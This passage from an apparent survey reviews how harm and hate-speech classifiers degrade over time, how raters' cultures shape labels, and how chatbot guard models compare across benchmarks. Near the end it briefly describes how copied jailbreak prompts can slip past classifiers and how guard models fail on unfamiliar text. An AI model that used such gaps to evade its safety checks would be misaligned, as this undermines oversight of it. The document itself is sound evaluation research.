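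Existing words take on new meanings. "Snowflake" is now also an insult for people who take offence easily, so "What a snowflake!", which was probably harmless in 1900, may be an insult today. This is concept shift if the classifier receives only those three words, although a longer message usually makes the meaning clear.

Concept shift also occurs when people change their minds about whether a statement is harmful, even though the meaning of its words hasn't changed. The newspaper advice to women on jumping rope to stay slender was once unremarkable, but Celadon's annotators scored it as severe gender bias.

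The topics people write about and the share of harmful texts change as well, often with the news. These two changes explain much of the decline researchers have measured.

### Training on old tweets and testing on new ones

In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) studied a website that monitors hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter. They trained AlBERTo, an Italian language model, on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested it on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each.

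| | September 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets in the sample | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Recall | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The fall in F1 is no evidence that AlBERTo or the simpler linear classifier had become worse at recognising hate. AlBERTo caught a larger share of the hateful tweets in February than in September. Its September figures imply a false-positive rate of about 17%. If recall and the false-positive rate had both stayed the same, the lower proportion of hateful tweets in February would alone have cut its F1 to about 0.32. The linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.26, and the same calculation predicts 0.25.

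The share of hateful tweets may have fallen less than the labels suggest. The annotators' guidelines used examples from earlier years, and Florio and colleagues suspect that these examples fitted the 2019 tweets poorly and made the labels inconsistent.

A better comparison uses two training sets and the same test month, so that the share of hateful tweets is equal for both. In October, AlBERTo had a macro F1 of 0.679 after training on September's 1,991 tweets and 0.674 after training on the 11,000 old ones. By February, the recent training set held about 10,000 tweets, and AlBERTo scored 0.679 with it and 0.587 with the old tweets. The recent data helped, but not only because it was recent. Twitter's interface had cut the old tweets off at 140 characters, while the recent ones were complete, like those in the test sets.

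Adding the old tweets to the recent ones lowered AlBERTo's macro F1 in four of the five months, by 0.01 to 0.02. Florio and colleagues estimate that training data should be at most six months older than the text to be classified. But their recent training tweets were at most five months older than the test tweets, and the old ones were at least nine months older, so the experiment did not test the ages in between, where that limit falls.

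In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared classifier results from chronological and random splits of five datasets. For the chronological split, they sorted the abusive and harmless posts separately by date, then put the earliest 70% of each group in the training set and the latest 15% in the test set. This kept the share of abusive posts the same in both sets.

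| Dataset | Period covered | Loss of macro F1 on later posts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English tweets, racism and sexism | 33 months | 16.9 |
| Italian tweets, hate against minorities | 26 months | 9.7 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.8 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 0.7 |
| English tweets, abuse and hate | 10 days | 0.5 |

The Chinese dataset covers by far the longest period but shows almost no loss. Its posts came from searches for general terms such as "feminism". The English dataset with the largest loss also drew on searches for an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, whose contestants became targets of abuse only late in the period. Their names hardly appeared in the earlier tweets used to train the classifier.

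A stronger model, already trained on 11 other hate-speech datasets, still lost 12.9 points. Its recall on abusive tweets fell from 84% to 40%, while its precision rose from 83% to 88%. An operator who checked only the flagged tweets would have thought the classifier was improving.

Jin and colleagues also tried deleting words tied to particular topics before training. This reduced the loss from 12.9 to as little as 9.7 points, but only because results on the random split got much worse. Macro F1 on the later tweets also fell, from 74.7 without deletion to 72.1. Deleting fewer words raised it only slightly above the original score, to 75.0.

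A general chatbot model with 30 billion parameters, however, scored higher on the later tweets (71.5) than on the random test set (64.3), with only a one-line prompt. The later tweets were therefore not inherently harder to classify, and more of them contained swear words. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier trained on the earlier tweets scored 66.3, below the chatbot model. The chatbot model's developers trained it years after people posted the tweets, so its training data may have included text about the show.

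### Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and included Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. The researchers asked the general language models to classify each post as "respectful" or "toxic". The table shows F1 on hateful posts.

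| Model | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Over the same years, most models' F1 on harmless posts rose, for example from 0.55 to 0.63 for mT0-large. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely on older meanings and miss newer insults. One of their examples is "gammon", which means a kind of ham but has also become a political insult.

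A falling share of hateful posts would produce the same pattern without any change in how well the models work. The paper doesn't list the yearly shares, but the scores of one of the weakest models make it possible to estimate them. FLAN-T5-small had an F1 of 0 on hateful posts every year, so it probably called every post respectful. For such a model, F1 on harmless posts depends only on s, the share of harmless posts:

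F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

Its F1 on harmless posts was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%.

Combined with these shares, GPT-4o's scores for 2017 imply a recall of about 81% and a false-positive rate of about 31%. If both rates had stayed the same, its F1 on hateful posts would have been about 0.63 in 2022. The changing mix of hateful and other posts therefore accounts for about four fifths of the fall from 0.76 to 0.60. Recall was still about 81% in 2022, so the rest of the fall came from the false-positive rate, which rose to about 36%. That rise could be chance, because the 2017 scores fit a sample of only about 120 posts.

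FLAN-T5-xl may really have done worse on later posts. The changing mix explains only about half of its fall, and its recall dropped from about 74% to 66%. But there are so few posts from 2017 that this drop could also be due to chance.

These datasets are also poorly suited to measuring changes in judgement. If annotators label posts from every year in one round, they apply the same standard to all of them. To measure a change in standards, researchers would need the same posts labelled in different years.

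### Sentences with new words

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new words directly with 341 pairs of Reddit sentences. The sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but one used an ordinary word where the other used a word, or a sense of a word, that emerged between 2020 and 2023. A model that handles both correctly should give them the same label.

Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. The rate was 16.0% for FLAN-T5-large, 14.9% for GPT-3.5, 9.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Perspective. OpenAI's moderation tool gave every sentence the same label, so its rate was 0%.

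Unfamiliar words probably did not cause these changes. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so words from 2022 should have given it more trouble than words from 2020, but it changed its label in 12.4% of pairs in both cases. Some models may be unstable whenever a word changes, whether the word is old or new. Pairs with two ordinary synonyms would have tested this, but the experiment had none. The scores also imply that only about 6% of the sentences were hateful, so the test provides little evidence about new insults.

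### Whether older benchmarks still rank models correctly

Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude more broadly that a model's rank on a fixed benchmark poorly predicts how well it handles changing language. They compared the models' ranks on four well-known hate-speech benchmarks with their ranks on the yearly posts and report correlations between −0.28 and −0.15. For the sentence pairs, the correlations range from −0.31 to 0.19. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so ranks on the benchmarks may be unrelated to ranks on the newer tests.

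But the scores in the paper's tables contradict these correlations. Ranking the 20 models by their published macro F1 gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the four benchmarks and the yearly posts, and 0.57 to 0.68 between the benchmarks and the sentence pairs. For instance, FLAN-T5-xl came first on the HateXplain benchmark and second on the yearly posts, while FLAN-T5-small was in the bottom two on both. The reported correlations probably come from a calculation error.

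The benchmarks separate good models from bad ones but are less useful for choosing among the good ones. GPT-4o ranked first on the yearly posts but ninth on HateXplain. Models with extra training on deliberately difficult examples did very well on the benchmarks but ranked in the middle on the yearly posts.

### Words that became insults

The Reddit posts cover only six years, and many words take longer to change meaning. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) looked for English words that have gained an insulting meaning but kept a harmless one. It used about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964 and about 50 million online posts from 2001 to 2024, mostly from extremist forums.

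They began with nine lists of offensive words and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Terms left |
|---|---|
| Nine lists combined | 21,263 |
| Singular words of at least four letters with a usable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| At least one offensive and one neutral definition, and enough uses in both periods | 2,503 |
| A language model confirms both kinds of meaning from the definitions | 522 |
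| Two other models find a change between the early twentieth century and today | 23 |
| Manual check | 19 |

To confirm the two kinds of meaning, the researchers gave a small language model each word's definitions without the word. Language models learn mostly from recent text, so one given the word might classify it by its current reputation and miss an older, harmless sense. When the researchers added worked examples and quotations, the model kept 2,427 of the 2,503 words, which made the filter almost useless.

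The next stage required the word to be visible. Two versions of Google's Gemini 3 classified each word twice, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once in the role of a modern one. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20% of the words they selected, and runs of different models shared about 5%. Franzese and colleagues therefore ran each model ten times, pooled its selections, and kept the words that both models had selected at least once.

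They took it as a good sign that this procedure recovered five words they had picked in advance, including "snowflake" and "shill". But the prompt for the historical linguist gave "snowflake" as an example of a word that was not offensive, so its recovery is weak evidence that the method works.

All 19 words moved from harmless to insulting. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to the newspapers, whose editors kept insults out of print except in rare quotations. A word that was once an insult and has since become harmless would rarely appear there in its insulting sense. Starting from a list of words that are offensive today adds to the bias, because such a list is unlikely to include words that are no longer offensive.

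The same restraint can make an old insult look new. People were calling one another swine long before 1770, but the word appears 37,265 times in the newspapers, presumably mostly in reports about farming. Its place on the list probably reflects how newspapers used the word more than how English speakers in general did.

Franzese and colleagues did not run a harm classifier on their 19 words, so the list is more useful as a source of test questions. A chatbot filter should pass "How do I photograph a snowflake?" and handle "Write a post calling my neighbour a snowflake" according to the operator's policy on insults. Such questions could expose some mistakes, but 19 words are far too few to estimate an error rate.

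### Modern classifiers on 250 years of books

In *CHRONOBERG*, Hegde, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected 25,061 English books published between 1750 and 2000 and looked for hateful sentences with a RoBERTa classifier, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool.

They had no human labels for harm, so they compared the classifiers with a measure of how positive or negative each sentence was. For each 50-year period, they estimated a word's tone from the 20 rated words whose usage was most similar in that period. The score for "asylum", for example, fell from 0.27 in the late eighteenth century to −0.65 in the late twentieth, on a scale from −1 to 1. A sentence's score was the average for the adjectives, verbs and adverbs in its most negative clause.

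Among the sentences that RoBERTa flagged as hateful, 59% had a positive tone in the earliest periods and about 50% in the latest. Hegde and colleagues conclude that classifiers struggle more with historical text. The decline fits that conclusion, but around half of all sentences in the books also had a positive tone, so even in the latest period the flagged sentences were no more negative than sentences picked at random. Either RoBERTa's flags were nearly meaningless on books or the tone scores have little to do with hate, and it is impossible to tell which without human labels.

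In the published examples, the classifiers seem to have reacted to words for groups of people, as they do in modern comments, rather than to words whose meanings have changed. All of them flagged "Black should never be worn at a wedding", which comes from the latest period and means the same today. RoBERTa and Perspective also flagged "Where is the woman to strew the flowers?", an eighteenth-century sentence in which no word has become an insult. OpenAI's tool did not flag that sentence, and overall its labels differed from RoBERTa's about 85% of the time.

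### What to expect from chatbot messages

No study appears to have trained a harm classifier on chatbot messages from one year and tested it on messages from a later one. Results for tweets, Reddit posts and books therefore have to serve as a guide, and some probably apply to chatbot messages better than others.

New topics are the most likely cause of errors. People ask chatbots about whatever is new, and the training data of a classifier built before a payment app existed contains no requests to defraud the app's users. Jailbreak prompts may cause the same problem. Once somebody publishes one that works, many others can copy it, and a classifier trained without similar examples may miss every copy, as the tweet classifiers missed abuse of the cooking contestants. The general form of the messages seems more stable, since the ChatGPT messages from 2023 and 2025 were almost all requests and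 questions.

New insults probably matter less than on social media, because much of the harm in chatbot messages lies in what people ask for. Changes in what counts as harmful may matter more, because a chatbot's operator can rewrite its policy in an afternoon, while public attitudes to a joke or a stereotype usually shift over years. If the operator decides to allow erotic fiction for adults, many of its old "harmful" labels immediately become wrong. A guard model that takes a written policy as input could in principle adapt without retraining.

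A direct test would need messages from at least two years, labelled by the same raters under one policy. Researchers would train a classifier on the earlier messages and compare its recall and false-positive rate on each year's messages. Relabelling some of the earlier messages under the current policy would separately measure how judgements had changed.

### The cost of keeping up to date

Operators also need dated test sets, which take a lot of labeling when harms are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, an operator needs about 290 harmful messages from each period. At ToxicChat's toxicity rate of 7.1%, raters would have to read about 4,100 random messages per period to find that many, and at a rate of 0.5%, about 58,000. Oversampling suspicious messages reduces the work but tends to miss new kinds of harm, because no filter flags them yet.

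Automatic monitoring is cheaper but can miss important changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) compared earlier and later comments from Civil Comments. The overall mix of text had changed too little to trigger an alarm, but the rate of attacks on identity groups had risen by 3.3 percentage points. Separate alarms for each kind of harm detected this increase. But these alarms depend on a classifier or human raters recognising the harm, so they work less well for kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet.

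*DriftGuard* recommends retraining on the riskiest and most uncertain examples instead of a balanced random sample. Retraining on those examples gave a better trade-off between catching toxic text and overall accuracy, although the random sample did better on one measure of missed toxic text.

Updating a classifier can make its new scores impossible to compare with its old ones, as researchers found after Perspective's unannounced retraining. An operator can avoid this by keeping the old version and running both versions on the same dated messages. Some safety classifiers take as input a separate language model's embeddings of a text, so an update to that model can break the classifier even when the classifier itself hasn't changed. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that operators of such classifiers usually assume the embeddings will stay nearly the same when the language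 model changes. To check that assumption, they have to rerun their labelled test messages after every update to either model.

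## Surveys of raters across cultures and languages

Even a classifier trained on recent messages can apply a standard that many of its users would reject, because most gold labels are majority votes and depend on who the raters were. To measure this effect, researchers have given the same texts to raters from different groups and countries.

### How a majority vote can erase a group

Suppose 100 people rate two chatbot answers. Seventy of them belong to group A and 30 to group B.

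| | Group A, "unsafe" | Group B, "unsafe" | All raters, "unsafe" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 100 | Safe |
| Second answer | 21 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 100 | Safe |

Each group is unanimous about the first answer, but the pooled vote hides group B's view. On the second answer, group membership makes no difference, and the 30 dissenters may have misread the question. Publishing the vote share with the label wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because it is 30% in both. Distinguishing them requires a record of who gave each rating.

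Most datasets also use far fewer raters. Five people drawn at random from these 100 would label either answer unsafe about 16% of the time, so the label depends partly on which raters are chosen.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings to look for such patterns in chatbot conversations. In conversations of at most five turns, people followed instructions to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer, and raters judged its last reply. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 people in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans, recruited to balance age and race. The researchers later removed 19 of these raters for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

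The Americans answered 16 questions about each reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A "yes" to any question made the rating unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the 990 conversations, used 40 ratings for each. In about a quarter of the conversations, 15 to 25 of the 40 raters voted "unsafe" and the rest voted "safe". For these conversations, a panel of five such raters would choose "unsafe" by majority between 28% and 72% of the time. The Indian raters disagreed with one another about twice as much as the American raters did, so a single label for the Indian raters would hide even more disagreement than one for the American raters.

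*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the American set. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 rated the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. At those rates, a majority vote would label the conversation unsafe about 84% of the time with a panel of five Black raters and about 25% of the time with a panel of five White raters.

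The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual. Across the whole dataset, they found no clear difference between most racial groups after accounting for other traits. Combinations of traits mattered more. They estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to choose something other than "safe".

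*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured whether raters in the same demographic group share a view. They divided the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, they shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and checked how often the shuffled groups gave a ratio as extreme as the real one.

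In the American set, the ratio was 1.26 for White men, 1.20 for Latina women and 0.54 for Asian women, who agreed with one another less than with other people. Only the result for White men remained statistically significant after correction for the nine groups tested. Even White men did not agree much with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 among them and 0.17 between them and everyone else, compared with 0.45 among the crowd workers who labelled attacks on Wikipedia. Most of the disagreement about these conversations is therefore between individuals, whatever their group.

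The same analysis of 4,554 online comments, rated by 4,309 people in 21 countries, found clearer groups. The ratio was 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, but close to 1 for the regions around India and China. Age also made a difference for the comments, but made no clear difference for the chatbot conversations. That may be because the comment survey had about 40 times as many raters and could detect smaller effects. Still, a developer can't assume the traits that divide raters of comments also divide raters of chatbot conversations.

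Experts disagreed with the crowd more than most groups disagreed with one another. Each of the 350 conversations also had a label from a trust and safety specialist, checked by a panel of five. This expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. A classifier that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would be marked wrong about a third of the time if the crowd's vote were the gold label. Ordinary conversations would probably cause less disagreement, since few users are trying to provoke the chatbot.

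### The same posts in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared how people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label hate speech in English. Their dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 social media posts, 980 from a mostly American collection and 150 from each of the other four countries. Five people from each country labelled each post as hate or not, and the majority decided that country's label.

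The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and those from four of the five matched on another 25.5%. Among pairs of countries, the labels from Australia and Britain matched most often, on 83.7% of posts, and those from Singapore and South Africa matched least often, on 74.0%.

Some of this disagreement would occur without any cultural difference, because two panels of five people rarely agree on everything. The researchers measured this by repeatedly drawing two random panels from the 25 ratings of each post, ignoring nationality. Those panels agreed on about 81% of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8%. Nationality therefore added about two percentage points of disagreement on average, but seven for Singapore and South Africa.

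This comparison probably understates the effect of culture, because the random panels mixed nationalities and so included some cultural disagreement. Two panels from the same country would make a better baseline, but that takes at least ten raters per country for each post.

Other features of the survey could exaggerate the effect. Singapore and South Africa, the pair that agreed least, also had the least agreement among their own raters (alphas of 0.34 and 0.35, against 0.46 in the United States), and noisy panels will disagree more with any other panel. The Singaporean raters were also recruited through a different platform from the others, which may account for some of the apparent effect of nationality.

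Posts on which all five of a country's raters agreed provide better evidence of a real difference, because noise matters less there. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, matched 95% of the unanimous American labels but only 87% of the unanimous Singaporean ones. Its judgements were closer to American opinion, and a developer who used it to label training data would have passed that bias on to the classifier.

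Telling GPT-4 to judge whether a post was hateful in a particular country didn't help. The instruction changed 6.5% to 8% of the answers, but when the prompt named Singapore, agreement with Singapore's labels fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.3%. Newer models may predict local opinion better, but a developer would need local labels to find out.

### Differences between individuals

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) examines differences among raters within one country. Its 17,280 American participants rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. The researchers deliberately included many comments that people were likely to disagree about. All five raters chose the same point on a five-point scale for only 15% of comments.

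The study estimated how each trait changed the odds of calling a comment toxic, with the other traits held constant. The last column shows the effect if people in the comparison group flagged 20% of comments.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 27% |
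| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 16% |

Religion mattered more than race, and the difference between men and women was too small to detect. Datasets that record only race, gender and age would miss some of the largest differences in this table.

The researchers then tested giving each person their own Perspective threshold. With one threshold for everyone, Perspective correctly predicted 37% of the time whether a person wanted a comment removed. Personal thresholds raised this to 68%, which the researchers report as an 86% improvement. Thresholds set by demographic group helped much less. Grouping people by age produced the largest gain, 20.6%, while grouping them by race slightly lowered accuracy.

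The improvement from personal thresholds is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose the single threshold to maximise F1, so it flagged nearly everything. Its precision and accuracy imply that people wanted about a third of the comments removed, so a program that removed nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. The personal thresholds were only slightly more accurate than that, and the researchers seem to have tested them on the same 20 comments per person that they used to set them. The experiment is stronger evidence that group thresholds don't help much than it is that personal thresholds do.

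### Values, knowledge and plain mistakes

Raters may disagree because they hold different values or because one of them made a mistake. Asking the same person the same questions twice can reveal mistakes. Nineteen people rated some of the 990 chatbot conversations in two rounds, four months apart. Eleven of them changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. Each conversation had 25 questions, so a rater could have answered at most 24,750 questions twice, which means this person changed at least about 13% of their earlier answers. Inattention or a different reading of the questions is a more likely cause than a change in values, because views of what is harmful seldom change that much in four months.

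When a single "yes" is enough to label a conversation unsafe, small mistakes can add up. If a rater wrongly ticks "yes" on 1% of questions, and the mistakes are independent, the rater will label about 15% of safe conversations unsafe after answering 16 questions about each. Raters with identical values would then often appear to disagree.

Some disagreements come from a lack of knowledge. One post in CREHate contains an Australian slur for Aboriginal people. The Australian, British and South African panels called it hateful, and the American and Singaporean panels did not. The most likely explanation is that many raters in those two countries didn't know the word and would have changed their answer if somebody had explained it. More information might not settle the disagreement over another post, which complains that Malays act "holier than thou". The Australian and British panels called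 it hateful, but the panel in Singapore, where many Malays live, did not.

Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the disputed posts and attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjective factors such as personal opinions on divisive topics. These shares are only rough estimates, because two of the researchers judged the causes by reading the posts and did not ask the raters for their reasons.

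Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. Developers can reduce mistakes with clearer questions, repeated ratings and more raters, and fill gaps in knowledge by recruiting people who know the local language, but these steps won't remove differences in values. Prabhakaran and colleagues can show that a group's ratings differ consistently from other people's, but they acknowledge that their method doesn't separate disagreements worth keeping from those caused by, for example, poor training on one rating platform.

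### German tweets and Hindi insults

Scores can differ between languages because of faults in the classifier, even when people's judgements don't differ. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score German tweets about Covid vaccines and English machine translations of the same tweets. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a moderator using the recommended threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many in German as in English. Across all the thresholds tested, the median increase in removals was about 430%.

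Machine translation can soften insults, but that doesn't explain the gap between German and English scores. Italian tweets scored almost the same in Italian and in English, and German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones. The ten most common scores, each repeated to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the results for tweets from German-speaking countries, which looks like a technical fault. Scoring a few thousand translated texts was enough to find this fault, which a survey of German opinion would not have fixed.

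The opposite error occurs when a classifier fails to recognize a word. Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found that Perspective gave an English sentence containing a common Hindi insult a score of 0.10, but 0.97 when the insult was replaced with its English equivalent. "You are a Tamilian!", which says that someone is from a Tamil-speaking community, scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag the harmless remark about being Tamilian and miss the Hindi insult.

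The researchers found such words by searching 73 million tweets from seven countries for terms unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They put each term into 33 template sentences to see how it changed the score, then asked 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were. The raters mostly confirmed the errors. Raters in India found words such as "muslim" and "feminist", which raised Perspective's scores, no more offensive than words that left the scores unchanged.

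Training on local text doesn't always help much. Nogara and colleagues cite a classifier built for German messages on Telegram, a messaging service, which had an F1 of 54.8% on those messages, compared with 53.5% for Perspective. The small gain suggests that the messages were hard to classify for other reasons too. Local data is more clearly useful for testing. In CREHate, GPT-4 agreed with every country's raters more often on posts from the mostly American collection than on posts collected in the four other countries, so testing on the mostly American collection alone would have overstated its accuracy.

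### How training labels produce bias against dialects and identities

A classifier can learn to flag identity terms even if every training label is correct. Suppose 400 training comments contain the word "gay", and 300 of them are insults because people in comment threads often use the word to attack someone. Raising the harm score of any text with that word lowers the training loss, so "I am a gay man" gets a high score. Developers can reduce this error by adding harmless texts that contain the word to the training data.

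With dialects, the labels themselves may also be wrong. A rater who doesn't speak African-American English may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, or a reclaimed slur for an attack. These errors are systematic, like the LLM labelers' errors over the word "you", so the classifier learns to treat the dialect's spelling and grammar as signs of toxicity. Someone who knows the dialect has to relabel the texts.

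Hartmann and colleagues report that academic classifiers also over-flag African-American English, so the problem isn't unique to Perspective. Nobody outside Jigsaw can determine why Perspective does this. The cause could be the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

Hiring raters from different backgrounds may help less than expected. Homan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which raters' backgrounds and beliefs were more closely linked to their judgments of anti-Black posts than to their judgments of posts in African-American English. If that holds more widely, raters of many backgrounds misjudge the dialect, and familiarity with it matters more than demographic balance. Aroyo and colleagues mention that adding a classifier specialised in African-American English to the main one has reduced the bias.

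### Whose judgement a label should carry

Supporters of one shared standard can point out that it treats the same message the same way whoever sends it, and makes results from different services comparable. The main objection is that a "shared" standard is often just the opinion of whoever did the rating, as the lynching example shows. But a shared standard doesn't have to be a simple majority vote. Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity, and scores to reflect how many people agree. A contested text would then get a middling score instead of a confident label, although somebody would still have to choose the threshold.

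Separate labels for each demographic group would keep minority views that a vote of all raters discards. But people in the same group often disagree, and group thresholds brought little benefit in Kumar and colleagues' survey. A chatbot filter that used such thresholds would also have to know or guess each user's race or religion. Developers can avoid that by using group labels only for testing. They would measure a classifier's recall separately against the labels of, say, Black and White raters, and investigate any large gap. They would still need personal information about the raters.

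A third option is for each deployer to choose a written policy, which a guard model then applies. The main objection is that the people most affected may have no say in what the policy counts as harm. But users and critics can read a published policy and argue with it, whereas they can't inspect the views behind an undocumented vote. A written policy also makes mistakes easier to identify. If two raters apply the same rule and disagree, either the rule is unclear or one of them has misapplied it.

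For chatbots, a written policy seems the best of the three, provided that developers also test it with group labels. To handle harmful requests, operators need a rule about what the chatbot may do more than a poll about what sounds rude. The policy has to be specific, since naming a country did not help GPT-4. Local people should also check its examples. Ghosh and colleagues expected Nigerian raters to find a group of words that included "feminist" and "africans" harmless. The raters judged it slightly more offensive than a group that was supposed to contain local insults.

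## Benchmark comparisons across domains and attempts at adaptation

A guard model has to apply its policy to messages unlike its training text. Developers usually check whether it can by running it on several public test sets. The sets differ in their texts, definitions of harm and share of harmful items, so comparing a model's scores across them is a rough test of transfer.

### Six common test sets

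The table draws partly on the short descriptions in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a small guard model of that name.

| Test set | Contents | Text to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Public texts labelled under OpenAI's categories, such as hate, sexual content and self-harm | A single text |
| ToxicChat | Opening messages from real users of Vicuna | The user's message |
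| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts and answers covering many kinds of harm | Either |
| WildGuardTest | A varied mix of harmful and harmless prompts, with answers | Either |
| BeaverTails | Questions paired with a chatbot's answers | The answer |
| XSTest | Harmless questions that look dangerous, and truly dangerous ones | The question, or the answer in a later version |

ToxicChat is the only one of these benchmarks that consists entirely of messages people typed to a public chatbot. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a test set built from public text because OpenAI could not release its customers' messages for privacy and legal reasons.

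The share of harmful items also varies, from 7.1% in ToxicChat to 31% in OpenAI's set and roughly half in XSTest. The same classifier gets a lower F1 when a smaller share of items is harmful, so a guard model's lower score on ToxicChat does not by itself show poor transfer. It is safer to compare models within each set and check whether their ranking changes between sets.

### Guard models on the same items

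In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve released guard models and their own, LLaDA-Guard, on the same items with a threshold of 0.5. Most guard models predict a one-word verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were harmful and if it were harmless, then compares the two. Its training data came from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, which includes WildGuardTest, so neither dataset could serve as a held-out test.

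For model families with several sizes, the table shows the size with the highest average F1. The last column gives the share of prompts that each model classified as harmless in PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words.

| Guard model | ToxicChat, F1 (%) | OpenAI, F1 (%) | XSTest, F1 (%) | BeaverTails, F1 (%) | PHTest, passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 77.6 | 75.1 | 88.8 | 82.2 | 87.9 |
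| NemoGuard 8B | 76.8 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 80.3 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 72.8 | 73.0 | 85.5 | 81.1 | 73.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.6 | 72.6 | 94.6 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.9 | 68.5 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 80.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.3 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 68.8 | 89.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.0 | 79.1 | 88.4 | 67.8 | 94.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.2 | 73.7 | 83.4 | 69.8 | 93.2 |

The models' ranking changes a great deal between benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 has the highest F1 on OpenAI's set and the lowest on BeaverTails, and the reverse is true of Qwen3Guard. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between these two sets is −0.88. A developer who used OpenAI's set to choose a model for checking a chatbot's answers would probably have done better choosing at random. The gap between the best and worst model is 11 points on OpenAI's set, 13 on XSTest, 19 on BeaverTails and 26 on ToxicChat.

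Much of the reversal comes from the threshold. Lek and colleagues also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall without needing a threshold. On OpenAI's set, Llama Guard 3 has an AUPRC of 87.3% and Qwen3Guard 86.2%, so they rank the texts about equally well. On BeaverTails, the 2B and 9B versions of ShieldGemma have almost the same AUPRC (86.8%), but their F1 scores are 25% and 69%. At a threshold of 0.5, the smaller model misses most of the harmful answers that it ranks correctly.

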